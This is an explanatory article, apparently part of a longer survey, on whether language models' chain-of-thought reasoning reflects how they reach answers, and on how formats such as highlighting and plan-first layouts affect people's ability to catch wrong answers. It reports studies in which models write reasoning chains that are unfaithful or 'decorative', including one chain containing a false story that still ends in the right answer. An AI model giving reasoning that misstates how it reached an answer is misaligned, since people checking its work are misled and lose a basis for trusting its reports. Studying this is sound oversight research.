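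The experts could not observe how the models reached their answers, so they relied on signs in the text, most often skipped steps and one-sided explanations. Their label is therefore close to a judgement of the quality of the chain's argument. One of their examples is a question about the surname of a man called Bernie who became famous for a controversial act in the 1980s. The chain contains a false story about someone being bitten on the New York subway but ends with the right name, Goetz.

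*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested newer models in a different way, by examining how often an answer depended on a given step in the chain. For general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, under 18% of steps were necessary in this sense, and the paper calls their reasoning "decorative". For OpenAI's o4-mini, 74% to 88% of steps were necessary on five of six tasks, but only 24% on medical questions. Steps can be true even when the answer does not depend on them. For example, one task was to judge whether a review is positive or negative, which a strong model can do without written steps.

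Rates of unfaithfulness depend heavily on the test. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites earlier research in which chains were faithful 25% of the time for a Claude model and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Yet DeepSeek-R1 failed on just 0.37% of the reversed pairs.

### How the format affects human readers

A clear format may also change how carefully people read. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) used eight demonstrations to teach models highlighted chain of thought. The model repeats the question with its key facts marked, then marks the same facts in its answer, and the reader sees the matching passages in colour. The format raised accuracy by an average of 2.0 to 2.6 percentage points in four groups of tasks, and by more on trick puzzles.

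The researchers then asked 63 students to judge whether answers to arithmetic and reading questions were right. Half the answers in the pool were wrong. Each student saw either highlighted chains or the same chains without the colours, and had two minutes per question.

| | Plain chains | Highlighted chains |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers that students accepted | 78.8% | 84.5% |
| Wrong answers that students rejected | 72.2% | 54.8% |
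| Average time | 62 seconds | 47 seconds |

Highlights made students quicker and more willing to accept an answer, whether or not it was right. Students accepted 45% of the wrong answers with highlights and 28% without. Students varied a lot, and the improvement in judging right answers is small enough to be due to chance, but the decline in judging wrong answers probably is not.

Nguyen and colleagues expect highlights to improve readers' overall accuracy because models are usually right. By their figures, highlights improve it when more than about 75% of the answers are right. But overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether checking is worthwhile. If 90% of answers were right, students would judge about 82% correctly with highlights and 78% without, while someone who accepted every answer would score 90%. Checking is meant to catch wrong answers, and students would let through 4.5 of them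 per 100 outputs with highlights, compared with 2.8 without.

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, compared six layouts for GPT-5's solutions. They started with 27 problems that GPT-5 had solved correctly in every layout, and inserted a single error into some of the solutions. Fifty participants then tried to find the faulty step. The results for the four layouts with the most visible structure or the plainest steps were:

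| Layout | Preferred overall | Found the faulty step | False alarms on sound solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step chain | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| Plan first, then solution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| Series of smaller questions | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |
| General template, then solution | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% |

People found errors best in the plain chain, although slightly more preferred the layout with a plan. Lim and colleagues give much weight to the false alarms, but each participant judged only one solution per layout in this part of the study. Rates of 7.7% and 20.8% would fit 2 false alarms in 26 judgements and 5 in 24, a difference that could easily be chance. The difference between the plain and planned chains in how often people found the faulty step is much harder to attribute to chance.

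Participants also saw the same problem in all six layouts, some with an error and some without, so they could have noticed that two solutions disagreed. A reader with one output can't do this. The prompts that produced the layouts also changed the wording and level of detail, so the planned solutions may have been harder to check for reasons unrelated to the plan.

### Checking one output

Take an invented problem. A school buys 6 boxes of 12 pencils. Teachers hand out 40 pencils on Monday and a quarter of the remaining pencils on Tuesday. How many are left? The right answer is 24. A model that has read four worked examples writes:

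"The school bought 6 * 12 = 72 pencils. After Monday, it had 72 - 40 = 36. On Tuesday, teachers handed out 36 / 4 = 9. That leaves 36 - 9 = 27. So the answer is 27."

The output passes the adherence test that Yang and colleagues used. Recomputing the steps reveals the error, because 72 - 40 is 32. Comparing the last step with the answer line does not, since both give 27. Asking the model again without demonstrations will probably help, because it is unlikely to make the same subtraction error twice.

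Other errors in the same format need other checks. The model might calculate 24 correctly but then write "So the answer is 8", or it might stop after working out that teachers handed out 8 pencils on Tuesday.

| Error | Recompute each step | Compare last step with answer line | Ask again without demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong subtraction, answer 27 | Finds it | Misses it | Probably finds it |
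| Steps reach 24, answer line says 8 | Misses it | Finds it | Probably finds it |
| Steps stop at 8, answer line says 8 | Misses it | Misses it | May find it |

The last error is the kind LaMDA made with the two recipes. To catch it, the reader has to go back to the problem and check what the 8 stands for. Going back also helps when the problem itself is faulty. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026), some prompts contained contradictory premises, and models usually followed a valid-looking chain to the answer True without detecting the contradiction. A reader who recomputes each step in such a chain may find no error.

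Asking again without demonstrations removes errors the model copied from them, such as the extra cooking time in the potato problem. It is less effective against errors the model tends to make anyway. When Rao and colleagues reran the 31 logic problems, the same mismatch between steps and answer returned in 46% of cases, so a second attempt would have given readers no reason to suspect those answers.

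Results from *BrainBench* (2026), a set of common-sense questions, suggest a similar limit for stronger models. Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking scored 80.3% on accuracy and 74.0% on consistency. If consistency means the share of questions it got right on every run, then it got the remaining questions right only about 24% of the time. Asking one of those again would usually produce another wrong answer, though not necessarily the same one.

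When reasoning models are wrong, they may often give the same wrong answer. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports that their wrong answers on MATH-500 coincided more often than those of other models. Two matching answers from a reasoning model are then weaker evidence of correctness than they seem.

Changing a question can expose an error that repeating it would miss. Asking Gemini 2.5 Flash again whether the Salar de Arizaro is south of the Ajay River would most likely have produced another no, but reversing the question revealed the contradiction. For the pencils, a reader could ask how many the teachers handed out over the two days. If the model answers 48, then 24 of the 72 should be left, which contradicts both 27 and 8. This shows that at least one answer is wrong, but the reader still has to do the arithmetic to find out which.
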